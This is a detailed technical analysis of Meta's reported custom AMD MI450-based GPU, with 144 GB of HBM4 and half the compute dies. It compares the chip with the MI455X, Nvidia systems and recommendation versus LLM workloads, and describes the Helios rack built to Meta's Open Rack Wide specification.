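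Four compute dies with 32 active work group processors (WGPs) each would give the custom GPU 128 WGPs. Each WGP can do 65,536 FP4 operations per clock cycle, so at the standard 2.4 billion cycles per second the GPU would reach 128 × 65,536 × 2.4 billion operations per second, or about 20.1 petaflops. The clock speed is an assumption. A smaller chip is easier to cool, so AMD might run it faster, and a 10% higher clock would give 22.1 petaflops. Meta might equally prefer a slower clock to save power.

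The custom GPU would have half the MI455X's bandwidth and half its peak arithmetic, so it would still need about 1,730 operations per byte to stay fully busy. But it would have a third of the memory, so it could read all 144 GB in about 12 milliseconds, while the MI455X needs about 19 to read its 432 GB. Two custom GPUs would match one MI455X in arithmetic and bandwidth but hold 288 GB instead of 432.

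### Meta's GPU beside the MI450X and MI455X

In the table, "stated" figures are those AMD has published or described as equal to the MI455X's. "Reported" figures come from SemiAnalysis, and "inferred" figures are calculated or deduced from the stated and reported ones.

| | Meta's custom GPU | MI450X | MI455X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute dies | 4 (reported) | 8 (inferred) | 8 (stated) |
| Active WGPs | 128 (inferred) | 256 (inferred) | 256 (stated) |
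| HBM4 stacks | 6 × 24 GB (reported) | 12 × 24 GB (inferred) | 12 × 36 GB (stated) |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB (reported) | 288 GB (stated) | 432 GB (stated) |
| Memory bandwidth | About 11.7 TB/s (inferred) | 23.3 TB/s (stated) | 23.3 TB/s (stated) |
| Peak FP4 | About 20.1 petaflops (inferred) | 40.3 petaflops (stated) | 40.3 petaflops (stated) |
| Peak FP8 | About 10.1 petaflops (inferred) | 20.1 petaflops (stated) | 20.1 petaflops (stated) |
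| Peak 16-bit | About 2.5 petaflops (inferred) | 5.0 petaflops (stated) | 5.0 petaflops (stated) |
| L2 cache | 96 MB (inferred) | 192 MB (inferred) | 192 MB (stated) |
| Links to other GPUs in the rack | 3.6 TB/s (assumed by SemiAnalysis) | 3.6 TB/s (stated) | 3.6 TB/s (stated) |

If the MI450X has twelve memory stacks, as its bandwidth suggests, Meta's GPU would have half the dies, memory and bandwidth of an MI450X, and AMD could use the same 24 GB stacks in both.

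The chip names make the press coverage hard to follow. When Ma and colleagues wrote in July that Meta was getting a cut-down "MI450X", they used that name for the full-size chip, not the later 288 GB product. A reader of that article now could easily conclude that Meta is buying the 288 GB chip, or a version with half its memory, rather than a chip with a third of the MI455X's memory. Both fractions give 144 GB, so the memory figure doesn't show which chip Meta's version is based on. Tom's Hardware also calls Meta's part a "custom Instinct MI455X" in one place.

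### How much software the chips can share

On the February call, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research asked how much of Meta's investment in ROCm would be useful beyond its own chip, since he imagined that "custom hardware also means custom software". Su told him to think of "95-plus percent" as transferable, because the underlying software all uses the MI450 architecture. AMD's other customers benefit from Meta's programming work only if it also runs on the GPUs they can buy.

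Meta's engineers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta created. A line of PyTorch might multiply two grids of numbers without specifying a chip. ROCm's libraries supply a kernel, a small program that does the multiplication on the GPU, and a compiler translates the kernel into the compute die's instructions. If Meta's GPU uses the same compute dies as the MI455X, it has the same instructions, 32-thread waves, registers and local memory, so a kernel compiled for one should run on the other.

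The number of dies rarely affects whether a kernel produces the right answer. A kernel divides its work into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to a free WGP. With half as many WGPs, the GPU needs more rounds to run them all.

It can affect the speed, though. Suppose a job has 384 equal blocks and each WGP handles one at a time. Meta's GPU, with 128 WGPs, finishes in three full rounds. The MI455X, with 256, needs two rounds, and half of its WGPs sit idle in the second. It therefore finishes only 1.5 times as fast with twice the WGPs. An engineer working on the MI455X would rather divide the job into 256 or 512 blocks, and either number also fills every round on Meta's GPU. Tuning for the MI455X should therefore carry over to Meta's GPU more reliably than the other way around. That is a modest drawback for AMD, which hopes that Meta's work will help its other customers.

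Memory requires more retuning because it determines how engineers divide a model among GPUs. DeepSeek-R1's FP4 weights fit on one MI455X but need three of Meta's GPUs. A model with one trillion parameters in FP8 needs seven of Meta's GPUs instead of three MI455Xs. Those seven would have only 8 GB left for users' conversations, so in practice an operator would use eight or more. Engineers have to choose a new division of the model, adjust the timing of the exchanges that each split adds between GPUs, and reconsider how many users to serve at once.

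Meta's GPU may be simpler to program in one respect. A GPU with one fabric and cache die has a single L2 cache shared by all its compute dies, so programmers don't have to choose which half of the GPU to put data in. Meta's GPU would also presumably allow at most four partitions instead of eight, which would change the settings for dividing it among several programs.

AMD and Meta may have been able to start this work before the custom chips were finished. Half of an MI455X, run as its own partition, is close to the reported design except that it has 216 GB of memory. If the software used only 144 GB of that, the partition would be a reasonable stand-in for Meta's GPU. Neither company has said that it tests this way.

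AMD makes a similar promise for its public products, saying on its MI400 series page that the shared ROCm foundation keeps models and tools consistent across the family. Peddie writes that teams can move models among the three public chips without rewriting code. For Meta, moving from the MI350 series to either version of the MI450 design is probably the bigger job, since handwritten code for 64-thread waves has to change.

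Su's 95% is best read as a rough judgment, because she didn't say whether she meant lines of code, engineers' time or something else. The remaining 5% can still take a lot of work if it includes the kernels that run most often. Her reasoning is still sound, because the shared compute die saves Meta from maintaining a separate compiler and set of libraries, which would be a large part of the cost of a full custom chip.

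### What the companies have said since July

As of early December 2026, neither AMD nor Meta appears to have publicly confirmed, denied or changed the reported specification, though both have had occasions to do so.

The first came within a day of the SemiAnalysis article, at the event where AMD launched the MI455X. Su appeared with Santosh Janardhan, who runs Meta's infrastructure organization, which SemiAnalysis had just criticized. In its article about their conversation, AMD wrote that Meta "plans to deploy a custom Instinct MI450-based GPU" and presented it as the next step after the MI300X and MI350X. So the custom chip was still planned, but AMD did not describe its size or mention the criticism.

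AMD next reported quarterly results on November 3. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) quotes Su as saying that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume and that lead customers, including Meta, had brought their first Helios racks online. She said both in one sentence but was listing five customers together and did not specify which GPU each had, so the quote does not establish whether Meta's first racks contain standard MI455Xs. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the same call, the main topics were limited supply, the weak PC market and the accounting for customers' warrants.

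When AMD expanded the MI400 series on November 12, it again listed no product for Meta. The omission is weak evidence either way, because AMD has no need to advertise a chip that only one customer can buy.

The design may also have changed after July. Ma and colleagues described the custom GPU as Meta's choice, but also discussed what would happen "if the half MI450 design is chosen" and publicly urged AMD to supply the normal version instead. The chiplet design would make a late switch easier than usual, since the same compute dies can go into either package. AMD would still have memory stacks, package bases and boards that it had ordered for the smaller GPU. It also had little time to switch, because in February it had planned to begin production shipments of Meta's version before the end of 2026.

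## Why Meta might want a smaller GPU, and the case against it

The teams behind Meta's recommendation systems chose the half-size GPU for their own models, according to Ma and colleagues, who call the choice a disaster. Meta has not explained the choice. To judge it, we need to consider what those models require from a server, what the smaller chip saves, and how one of Meta's earlier custom servers turned out.

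### How a recommendation model serves one request

In February 2026, MLCommons introduced DLRMv3, an MLPerf benchmark built on the same architecture as some of Meta's ranking models. Its embedding table has a billion rows of 512 numbers and takes up about 1 TB. A request goes through these steps:

1. A cheaper model picks about 2,000 candidates from the full set of items. The benchmark starts after this step.
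2. A CPU collects the user's history of up to about 7,000 past interactions and groups the request with others that arrive at about the same time.
3. The CPU looks up the embedding row of every item in the history and every candidate. Each row is about 1 KB, and the rows lie scattered across the table. All 9,000 lookups together fetch about 9 MB, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the table holds.
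4. The server copies these rows from the CPU's memory to the GPU.
5. The GPU runs the history through five layers of arithmetic and reuses the result to score all the candidates.

The server must finish this within 80 ms for 99% of requests. MLCommons' sample program took 60 ms on average on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Queueing and batching took 13 ms, the lookups 3 ms, copying to the GPU 15 ms, other CPU overhead 3 ms, and the GPU's arithmetic 26 ms. More than half the time was spent getting data ready for the GPU, though the program is unoptimized Python and a production system would be faster.

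Pinterest splits the job between CPU and GPU servers. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes a system in which the ads server first fetches the embeddings from a CPU server and then has a GPU server score them. *PinFM* (2025), which covers another Pinterest model, explains that the big table stays on CPU machines because it would otherwise take up limited GPU memory that the rest of the model needs.

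Generating text with an LLM puts a very different load on the hardware. For each token, DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights, which take up 18.5 GB in FP4.

| | Ranking for one request (DLRMv3) | Writing one token (DeepSeek-R1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main data fetched | About 9 MB, in 9,000 scattered rows | About 18.5 GB, in long, orderly blocks |
| Where it sits | Ordinary server memory | HBM |
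| Arithmetic | About 260 billion operations | About 74 billion operations |
| Work for the CPU | Collecting the history, looking up rows, copying them | Little besides sending instructions |

*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (Wu et al., 2024) reports that, in the several generative models measured, generating one token at a time was a critical source of delay, and the GPU was idle for most of that time.

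Recommendation used to need much less arithmetic than the table suggests. The previous benchmark, DLRMv2, took about 40 million operations per candidate. MLCommons gives 260 billion for DLRMv3, a 6,500-fold increase, but most of those operations process the user's history, which the GPU does once for all 2,000 candidates. That works out to 130 million operations per candidate, plus the work of scoring each one. A whole request therefore needs several times as much arithmetic as it did three years earlier.

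Meta's production models are also coming to need more arithmetic. The Adaptive Ranking Model has helped choose ads on Instagram since late 2025. Meta (2026) compares its complexity to that of top LLMs, at around 10 billion operations per token, though it has to answer in about 100 ms. The best argument for a GPU with fewer compute dies is that Meta's models need lots of memory and little arithmetic, and this is becoming less true.

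### The CPU-to-GPU ratio

According to Ma and colleagues, Meta halved the GPU to get more CPU compute relative to GPU compute. A standard Helios rack has 18 EPYC CPUs and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every four GPUs. If Meta's rack keeps the same numbers, each CPU still serves four GPUs, but those four do only as much arithmetic as two MI455Xs, so the ratio of CPU to GPU compute doubles.

For comparison, Meta already has Nvidia servers based on the Blackwell-generation GB200. The GB200 normally pairs one Grace CPU with two B200 GPUs, but Meta ordered a version with one CPU for each GPU. Grace has 72 cores, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Meta's CPU purchases, while Mujtaba lists EPYC processors with up to 256 cores for Helios. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives a 16-bit speed of 2.25 petaflops for the B200 in Meta's servers, and the table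 uses that figure.

| System | CPU cores per GPU | 16-bit petaflops per GPU | Cores per petaflop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GB200 | 36 | 2.25 | 16 |
| Meta's GB200 | 72 | 2.25 | 32 |
| Standard Helios | 64 | 5.0 | 13 |
| Helios with Meta's GPU | 64 | 2.5 | 25 |

The comparison is rough, because Grace and EPYC cores are not equally fast and Meta may use EPYC models with fewer cores, but it helps explain the decision. A standard Helios rack would have given Meta fewer CPU cores per petaflop than even the standard GB200, whose ratio Meta's recommendation teams had already found too low. Halving the GPU roughly restores the ratio they had.

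The link between CPU and GPU may offer a similar gain. If AMD kept the standard chip's input and output, as SemiAnalysis assumes, each of Meta's GPUs has the full 256 GB/s link to its host but only half the standard chip's computing power to supply with data. That would help with the copying step, which took 15 ms in the benchmark.

Meta's engineers have been moving work away from CPUs, which weakens this argument. *SilverTorch* (2025) describes how they moved the search for candidates from CPU services to model layers on the GPU, which they found 13.35 times as cost-efficient. For the Adaptive Ranking Model, they moved input data preparation from the requesting servers' CPUs to GPU machines. Some recommendation work remains on CPUs, though. *Mosaic* (2026), which covers a group of Meta models that summarize users, lists CPU inference as one of three ways Meta serves them.

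Meta could also put the extra CPUs in separate servers, as Pinterest does. The 9 MB of embeddings for one request would take about 0.2 ms to cross a 400 Gb/s network link, a small part of the 80 ms limit. Meta already buys Grace CPUs from Nvidia for servers that have no GPUs. Separate CPU servers would mean more machines to manage and more network traffic, but Meta could change their number from year to year, whereas the CPU-to-GPU ratio in a rack of half-size GPUs is fixed when AMD builds the chips.

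### What the smaller memory saves

Tom's Hardware expects that using less HBM4 will cut the custom chip's cost dramatically, and also mentions a smaller package and lower power use. It suggests that Meta could save tens of millions of dollars. That figure is surely too low if it covers the whole first gigawatt, since AMD expects tens of billions of dollars in revenue per gigawatt.

Going from 432 GB to 144 GB cuts memory per GPU by two thirds, but memory for the same computing power by only one third, because the smaller GPU has half the compute dies. Meta could save the same third by using shorter memory stacks on AMD's full-size MI450X. Expensive memory is therefore a good reason to use shorter stacks but not to remove half the compute dies, which only the CPU ratio explains.

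Recommendation models can probably also make good use of HBM. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, compared how fast the MI350X (288 GB) and Nvidia's B200 (180 GB) train ten of Meta's recommendation models. At equal batch sizes, the two chips were about equally fast. They then used the MI350X's extra memory to speed up training. For a feed-ranking model, they increased the batch size, stored intermediate results instead of recalculating them, and moved embedding tables from the CPU's memory into HBM, which together made training 26% faster. For a friend-recommendation model, doubling the batch size was enough to produce the same gain.

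Meta's in-house chip for training recommendation models, the MTIA 300, has plenty of memory too. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* lists it with 216 GB but only 0.6 petaflops of 16-bit compute.

| Chip | HBM | 16-bit petaflops | HBM per petaflop | Bandwidth per petaflop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTIA 300 | 216 GB | 0.6 | 360 GB | 10 TB/s |
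| MI350X | 288 GB | 2.3 | 125 GB | 3.5 TB/s |
| MI455X | 432 GB | 5.0 | 86 GB | 4.6 TB/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 2.25 | 80 GB | 3.6 TB/s |
| Meta's custom GPU (estimate) | 144 GB | 2.5 | 57 GB | 4.6 TB/s |

By this measure, Meta's custom GPU has the least memory of the five, and less than half as much as the MI350X, whose large memory Meta's engineers had just put to good use. That is hard to defend for training recommendation models.

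The case for a smaller GPU is stronger for inference. *Supporting Massive DLRM Inference through Software Defined Memory* found years ago that a model may read some of its embedding tables a thousand times per query and others only once, so the rarely used ones can sit in cheaper, slower memory. Tables that need HBM can be split across several GPUs. The Adaptive Ranking Model's embeddings approached a terabyte, too much for any single GPU, and Meta reports that splitting them across several cards matched the performance of a single card. A 1 TB table would need seven of Meta's custom MI450s, which is awkward but workable.

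### How much recommendation work Meta has

A specialized chip is worth its cost only if its owner can keep it busy, and there is good evidence that Meta can. In 2019, recommendation took up more than 79% of Facebook's AI inference cycles, according to *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-Based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019). LLMs have probably reduced that share since, but the absolute amount of recommendation computing has kept growing. Zhang and colleagues write that Meta uses hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference and trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs.

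Most of these training jobs are small by LLM standards. The middle half use between 8 and 64 GPUs, and 99% use no more than 128. In 16-bit arithmetic, Meta's custom GPU is about as fast as an MI350X, so most of the jobs would probably fit in a single rack of 72 if memory allowed. GEM, the model behind Meta's ads recommendations, is a big exception. Meta (2026) reports training it on several thousand GPUs at once, and says that long user histories push memory use so close to the limit that the GPUs have to recalculate results they cannot store.

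### SemiAnalysis's objection

Ma and colleagues object that the custom chip gives up the best thing about the MI450 design, which is how much computing power and memory it fits into one package. They do not dispute that the chip suits recommendation, but they call it "terrible for GenAI" and so of no interest to TBD Lab, the group that develops Meta's most advanced AI models. They also argue that it would not attract outside customers, which matters because Meta plans to sell computing capacity. The recommendation teams made the decision before TBD Lab existed, they add, and they expect the lab to choose Nvidia's Rubin now and AMD to lose most of its sales to Meta. They consider the standard chip competitive with Rubin.

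They also report that Zuckerberg has ordered that new systems work for the entire business, both generative AI and ranking and recommendation. A chip that only the recommendation teams want would go against that order.

Only SemiAnalysis reports that the custom GPU's design came before TBD Lab. Even if it did, Meta formed the lab in 2025 and signed the agreement with AMD in February 2026, so Meta's leaders could have consulted the lab before committing to a gigawatt of the GPUs.

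The worry about reassigning the chips is better founded. Tom's Hardware points out that Meta could move standard MI455Xs from recommendation to LLM training whenever its needs changed, but with the custom version it might end up with a huge number of GPUs made for the wrong mix of work. Meta already uses the MI350X to train both recommendation systems and LLMs, and Zhang and colleagues mention LLM training on clusters of more than 2,000 of them. Still, Meta has so much recommendation work that it is unlikely to run out of uses for one gigawatt of specialized GPUs, though filling all six gigawatts with them would be a much bigger risk.

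### The Ariel precedent

Ma and colleagues see the AMD chip as a repeat of Ariel, the version of Nvidia's GB200 that Meta ordered with one CPU per GPU. A standard GB200 board has one Grace CPU and two GPUs. Meta had one GPU left off each board, so a rack held 36 GPUs instead of 72. To get 72 working together, Meta had to cable two racks together, which took twice as many switches and sent some traffic through an extra switch.

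Meta's engineers presented the system in August 2025 under the name Catalina. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) shows the same 72 GPUs and 13.4 TB of GPU memory as in Nvidia's version, but 72 CPUs instead of 36 and 34.6 TB of CPU memory instead of 17.3 TB.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard system's. All of Meta's GB200s were of this type, so its LLM teams had to use them even though they didn't need the added CPUs and memory. Ma and colleagues estimate that this cost Meta billions of dollars. Meta went back to the standard configuration for the next generation, GB300.

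Part of that 14% was unrelated to the CPU ratio. Meta's engineers also expected two half-filled racks to be more stable than one full rack, but according to SemiAnalysis they were wrong. The cables between the racks also caused problems.

As with Ariel, Meta is paying for twice as many CPUs and switches per unit of computing power as everyone else. Ariel added 36 CPUs and a second rack to 72 complete GPUs. Meta's Helios rack instead keeps its 18 CPUs and removes half of each GPU, so it should be cheaper than a standard Helios rack. But Meta needs two of its racks to match the computing power of one standard rack, and those two have 36 CPUs and twice the switches.

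Neither company has published the prices that determine how much this costs. Mujtaba reports $5 million to $5.5 million for a standard Helios rack. Suppose the price is $5.25 million and the GPUs account for 80% of it, or $4.2 million. If a half-size GPU with a third of the memory costs 45% as much as a full one, Meta's rack costs $2.94 million: $1.89 million for the GPUs and $1.05 million for everything else. Two of them cost $5.88 million, 12% more than one standard rack. To match the standard rack's price, AMD would have to sell the smaller GPU for about 37.5% of the full one's price. The 80% and 45% are guesses, but the example shows how a rack with a much lower price can still cost more for a given amount of computing power. If the recommendation teams would otherwise have to buy the CPUs separately, the extra 12% may be worth paying.

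Meta's Helios rack avoids Ariel's cables between racks, but it gives up more for LLMs than Ariel did. Ariel still had 72 complete GPUs in one scale-up network, with all their memory. Meta's rack would have 72 half-size GPUs, with a third of the standard rack's memory.

### Fitting an LLM into 144 GB GPUs

We can work out how badly the chip suits a particular LLM, such as Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model whose dimensions are public. It was the largest model in the MLPerf Inference suite in April 2025, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025). Its 405 billion weights take up 405 GB in FP8.

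The model also needs working memory. For each token of a conversation, each of its 126 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers. That makes 2 × 126 × 1,024 = 258,048 numbers per token, or about 258 KB in FP8. A conversation of 32,000 tokens needs about 8.3 GB.

| What the GPUs must hold | Total | MI455Xs needed (432 GB) | Meta's GPUs needed (144 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights alone | 405 GB | 1 | 3 |
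| Weights and 32 conversations | 669 GB | 2 | 5 |
| Weights and 256 conversations | 2,519 GB | 6 | 18 |

One MI455X has the computing power of two of Meta's GPUs, so Meta would need 2, 4 and 12 of its own chips to match the MI455X on compute alone. To hold the same model and the same users, it needs 3, 5 and 18, which is 25% to 50% more compute silicon. These are minimums, and in practice an operator would probably use eight GPUs rather than five because models divide more evenly across eight.

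Five of Meta's chips do have more combined bandwidth than two MI455Xs, about 58 TB/s compared with 47 TB/s, so they can read all the weights in about 7 ms instead of 8.7 ms. Each user could get an answer slightly faster, unless the extra communication between GPUs uses up the time saved. Meta can run LLMs on this chip, but it would pay more for each conversation it keeps in memory.

Training a trillion-parameter model would be harder with the smaller GPU. It takes 16 TB of memory, which fits in one standard Helios rack, but a rack of Meta's GPUs holds only 10.4 TB. Meta would have to split the model between two racks and send some of its traffic over the slower network.

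SemiAnalysis was less concerned about memory capacity in an earlier article on AMD's MI350X and MI400 chips. It wrote that more HBM per GPU is "not as critical" once operators spread a model over many GPUs, and that bandwidth is far more important. Meta's chip has the same ratio of bandwidth to computing power as the MI455X. By that reasoning, the smaller memory would hurt LLM inference less than the 2026 article suggests, although the halved computing power per rack would still be a drawback.

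### Would TBD Lab prefer Rubin?

If TBD Lab could have either rack at no cost, it would surely take Rubin. These are the totals for 72 GPUs, using Nvidia's figure for dense FP4 arithmetic:

| 72 GPUs of each type | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak FP4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's custom GPU (estimate) | 10.4 TB | 840 TB/s | 1,450 petaflops |
| Nvidia Rubin | 20.7 TB | 1,580 TB/s | 2,520 petaflops |
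| AMD MI455X | 31.1 TB | 1,680 TB/s | 2,900 petaflops |

But the rack with Meta's GPU should also be much cheaper, so a fair comparison needs prices and measured speeds. Peddie (2026), in *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*, gives buyers the same advice even about the standard MI455X.

TBD Lab could easily get Rubin GPUs, because Meta announced a large agreement with Nvidia a week before the AMD deal. That agreement covers both Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, according to Industry Asia Pacific. Meta may have planned from the start to train its LLMs mostly on Nvidia's chips and use AMD's for other work. If so, the lab's lack of interest would not surprise anyone at Meta.

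It is less clear that AMD would lose most of its sales. Meta has committed to buying the first gigawatt and could order standard chips for the other five gigawatts. It also has a strong financial reason to keep buying from AMD. In another article, SemiAnalysis values the share warrant at close to a 105% rebate if it vests in full. At that value, Meta would benefit from finding an AMD chip that TBD Lab is willing to use.

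The standard chip might suit Meta's LLM work, since another LLM developer has ordered chips of the same generation. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is to receive 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so the order is not purely a judgment about the hardware, but it does support SemiAnalysis's view that the full-size chip can compete for LLM work.

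### What "efficient inference compute" covers

Zuckerberg's statement on the deal is the closest Meta has come to naming a purpose for the chips. TechRadar quotes him as mentioning "efficient inference compute" and "personal superintelligence" in the same sentence. The first phrase fits a recommendation chip, since ranking posts and ads is inference, but the second is about AI assistants, which run on LLMs.

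Some analysts took him to mean assistants. Futurum Group's *Will Meta’s Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* treats the custom GPU as inference hardware and connects it with personal agents. More CPU power per GPU would also help with those agents. But Futurum was writing about the February announcement, months before SemiAnalysis's July article drew wide attention to the reported 144 GB.

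Meta's plans for LLM inference make this reading less likely. Its MTIA 450, which it intends to deploy widely in early 2027, is designed mainly for AI inference and has 288 GB of memory, 18.4 TB/s of bandwidth and a 4-bit peak of 21 petaflops. The custom AMD chip would have about the same peak but half the memory and less than two thirds of the bandwidth. Meta has called memory bandwidth the most important factor in inference performance, so it would be strange for the company to ask AMD for so much less of it if the chip were mainly for LLMs. Recommendation inference, with many of the embeddings in the CPUs' memory, fits the reported design better.

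The closest thing to a reply to SemiAnalysis is AMD's article on its July event with Meta, in which AMD argues for matching "the right hardware to each workload". That is a fair argument for a chip like the one SemiAnalysis describes. But AMD also says in the article that "flexibility matters as much as scale", and a half-size GPU would give Meta less flexibility than the standard one.

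## The Helios rack and Meta's Open Rack Wide design

Meta had much more influence on the design of the rack than on its GPU, for which it could only choose among arrangements of AMD's existing chiplets. Helios follows Open Rack Wide (ORW), a specification that Meta introduced in October 2025 at the summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for sharing hardware designs.

Open Rack Wide (ORW) covers the frame and how it supplies power and cooling to the equipment inside. AMD designed Helios, a complete system of 72 GPUs, host CPUs and a network, to fit this frame. Meta has built its own version of Helios with a different layout. Press coverage often treats the three as one, as in Electronic Design's *Meta Unveils Helios Open Rack for AI Infrastructure* (2025). Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) presents ORW as Meta's own specification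 and Helios as AMD's rack.

AMD says ORW came out of a partnership with Meta and that Helios is the first design to use it. The OCP listed the specification among its newly approved contributions in April 2026, according to AAP's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI*. On its product page, AMD calls Helios "a reference design, not a product for sale". Other manufacturers build and sell systems based on it, and large customers can adapt it to their own data centers.

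### Why the rack is twice the usual width

An ORW rack is 120 cm wide, twice the width of the OCP's earlier standard, Open Rack V3 (ServeTheHome, *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*). The table compares Helios with a V3 frame made by nVent (Cabling Installation & Maintenance, *Rack Meets Requirements of OCP's Open Rack Version 3*).

| | nVent's Open Rack V3 frame | Helios in an ORW frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
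| Width | 60 cm | 120 cm |
| Depth | 107 cm | 130 cm |
| Space for equipment | 44 units | 44 units |
| Voltage of the busbar | 48 V | 50 V |
| Power | Up to 120 kW | Up to 245 kW |

Each unit is 48 mm high, so both racks have about 2.1 m of vertical space for equipment. The busbar is a thick metal bar at the back that supplies power to everything in the rack.

The first reason for the extra width is weight. AMD (2025) says that the wide layout lowers the weight per area of floor and makes repairs easier. A Helios compute tray weighs about 77 kg, so the 18 trays weigh nearly 1,400 kg, which is the full rated load of nVent's narrow frame before adding any switches or power equipment. Stronger narrow frames exist (Legrand offers one for about 2,270 kg), but the building's floor has to carry the weight too. The compute trays alone come to about 890 kg per square meter over the footprint of a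 Helios rack, compared with almost 2,200 kg over that of the nVent frame.

The extra width also gives designers more room inside each tray for large GPU packages, coolant pipes and cables. The server maker Wiwynn showed its own double-wide rack at the October 2025 summit. Data Center Frontier's *OCP Global Summit 2025 Highlights* attributes the design to the rising power of GPUs and the difficulty of carrying very fast electrical signals without distortion. The trays in Helios fill only part of the rack's width. Wccftech's *AMD Showcases Its Helios Rack-Scale Platform* describes a central equipment bay with service space along both sides.

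Helios is twice as wide as each rack in Catalina, Meta's Nvidia system, but it takes up about the same width of floor for the same number of GPUs because Catalina needed two racks for its 72 GPUs. Helios draws at most 245 kW, or about 122 kW per 60 cm of width, while the high-power version of Open Rack V3 that Meta (2024) introduced for Catalina supports up to 140 kW in a single-width rack.

Nvidia fits 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single-width rack, so AMD and Meta did not strictly need the extra space. They accepted a larger footprint in exchange for lower weight density and easier repairs. That is probably a good trade for a company whose data centers are limited more by power than by floor space.

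### A Helios rack from top to bottom

AMD's reference rack at the October 2025 summit had, from top to bottom, a management switch, power shelves, compute trays, network switches, more compute trays and more power shelves, as photographed in ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI450 Rack at OCP Summit* (2025). Teams that AMD gained by acquiring the server maker ZT Systems designed the rack. In the version AMD launched in July 2026, nine compute trays sit above the six switch trays and nine below, according to StorageReview. Placing the switches in the middle keeps every GPU within about half a rack of them.

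The power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at 50 V. For spare capacity, AMD lets operators choose one extra unit, a complete duplicate set, or four units sharing a load that three could carry. In the last arrangement, each unit would normally supply about 61 kW of a 245 kW load and could rise to 82 kW if another failed. Capacitor banks store enough energy for an orderly shutdown of the rack if the building loses power.

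The current flows from the shelves into the vertical busbar. Current is power divided by voltage, so a rack at full load needs 245,000 / 50 = 4,900 amperes, while a 120 kW rack at 48 V needs 2,500. Heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same bar would give off almost four times as much heat at 4,900 amperes as at 2,500. AMD therefore liquid-cools the busbar as well as the chips. For the older Open Rack standard, Legrand lists a liquid-cooled busbar rated at 5,000 amperes, and the next largest it lists carries 1,400.

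Each tray has a connector that clips onto the busbar. Circuits inside the tray reduce the 50 V to the much lower voltages the chips use.

**Compute trays.** Each of the 18 trays is one unit high and holds four MI455X GPUs and one EPYC Venice CPU. The reference design uses a 96-core Venice, which gives each GPU 24 CPU cores. Customers can instead fit the 256-core model, which uses the same socket and gives each GPU 64 cores. This gives Meta another way to get more CPU power per GPU besides halving the GPU, although the extra cores would not widen the link between the CPU and the GPUs.

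A tray also has 1 TB of ordinary memory, five slots for solid-state drives, up to 12 cards for the network between racks, and a separate network processor that connects it to the rest of the data center. The rack has 18 TB of ordinary memory in total, about half of what Catalina has for the same number of GPUs. Meta would probably want more, since recommendation models can keep their embedding tables there. AMD lists up to 36 TB per rack, slightly more than Catalina's 34.6 TB.

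**Switch trays and management.** The six switch trays connect the GPUs to one another, and each contains two Broadcom switch chips. The trays also run AMD Fabric Manager, the software that manages this network, so Helios has no separate management tray. Three copies run on small processors spread across the six trays, and the software keeps running if one tray is lost. A second program monitors power, temperature and leaks throughout the rack.

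The busbar, the coolant pipes and four cartridges of copper cables are at the back of the rack, behind the trays. When a technician slides a tray in, it connects to all three at once, with no cables to plug in by hand. ServeTheHome reports that this takes 265 pounds of force for a compute tray and 690 pounds for a switch tray, which has to mate 1,728 pairs of signal contacts. Levers across almost the full width of the switch tray make it possible to apply that much force.

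AMD says a technician can remove any tray without draining the coolant while the other 23 keep running. Computation on the removed tray stops. Operators can divide the rack into isolated groups of trays so that a failed tray interrupts only the job in its own group, which then restarts from its last saved state.

**Coolant.** Coolant enters through a pipe at the back, passes through each tray's connectors, absorbs heat from the chips and returns through a second pipe. A full rack needs about 385 liters per minute. AMD says the liquid removes roughly 89% of the heat, which is 218 kW at full load. If the coolant behaves like water, that flow warms by about 8°C on its way through the rack:

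218 kW ÷ (6.4 kg per second × 4.18 kJ per kg per °C) ≈ 8°C

The remaining 27 kW goes into the air of the room, so a data center full of these racks still needs substantial air conditioning.

### Totals for a standard rack and for Meta's

AMD lists the standard rack with up to 31 TB of HBM4 memory, 2.9 exaFLOPS in FP4 and 1.67 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which are the figures for one MI455X multiplied by 72. AMD's October 2025 figure of 1.4 petabytes per second was based on the slower memory speed it then planned, which a 2026 AMD brochure still lists.

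Neither AMD nor Meta has confirmed how many custom GPUs Meta puts in a rack. If there are 72, and each has the reported 144 GB of memory, the rack has 72 × 144 = 10,368 GB in total, or about 10.4 TB.

| | 72 MI455Xs | 72 custom GPUs (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM4 memory | 31.1 TB | 10.4 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.67 PB/s | 0.84 PB/s |
| Peak FP4 | 2.9 exaFLOPS | 1.45 exaFLOPS |
| Peak FP8 | 1.4 exaFLOPS | 0.72 exaFLOPS |
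| Ordinary memory, at 1 TB per tray | 18 TB | 18 TB |

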